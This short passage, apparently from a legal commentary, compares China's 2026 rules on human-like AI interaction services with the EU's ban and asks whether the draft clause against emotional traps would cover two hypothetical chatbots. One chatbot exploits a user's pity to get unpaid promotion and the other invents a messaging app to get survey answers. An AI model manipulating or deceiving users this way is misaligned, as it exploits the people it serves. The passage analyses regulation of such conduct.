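China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 dealt more directly with the appeal itself, barring providers from using misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Unlike the EU's ban, that clause did not mention significant harm. Its wording could have covered a chatbot that used a person's pity to get weeks of unpaid promotion, but probably not one that invented a messaging app to get five survey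 answers, because spending a few minutes on a survey is hardly an unreasonable decision.
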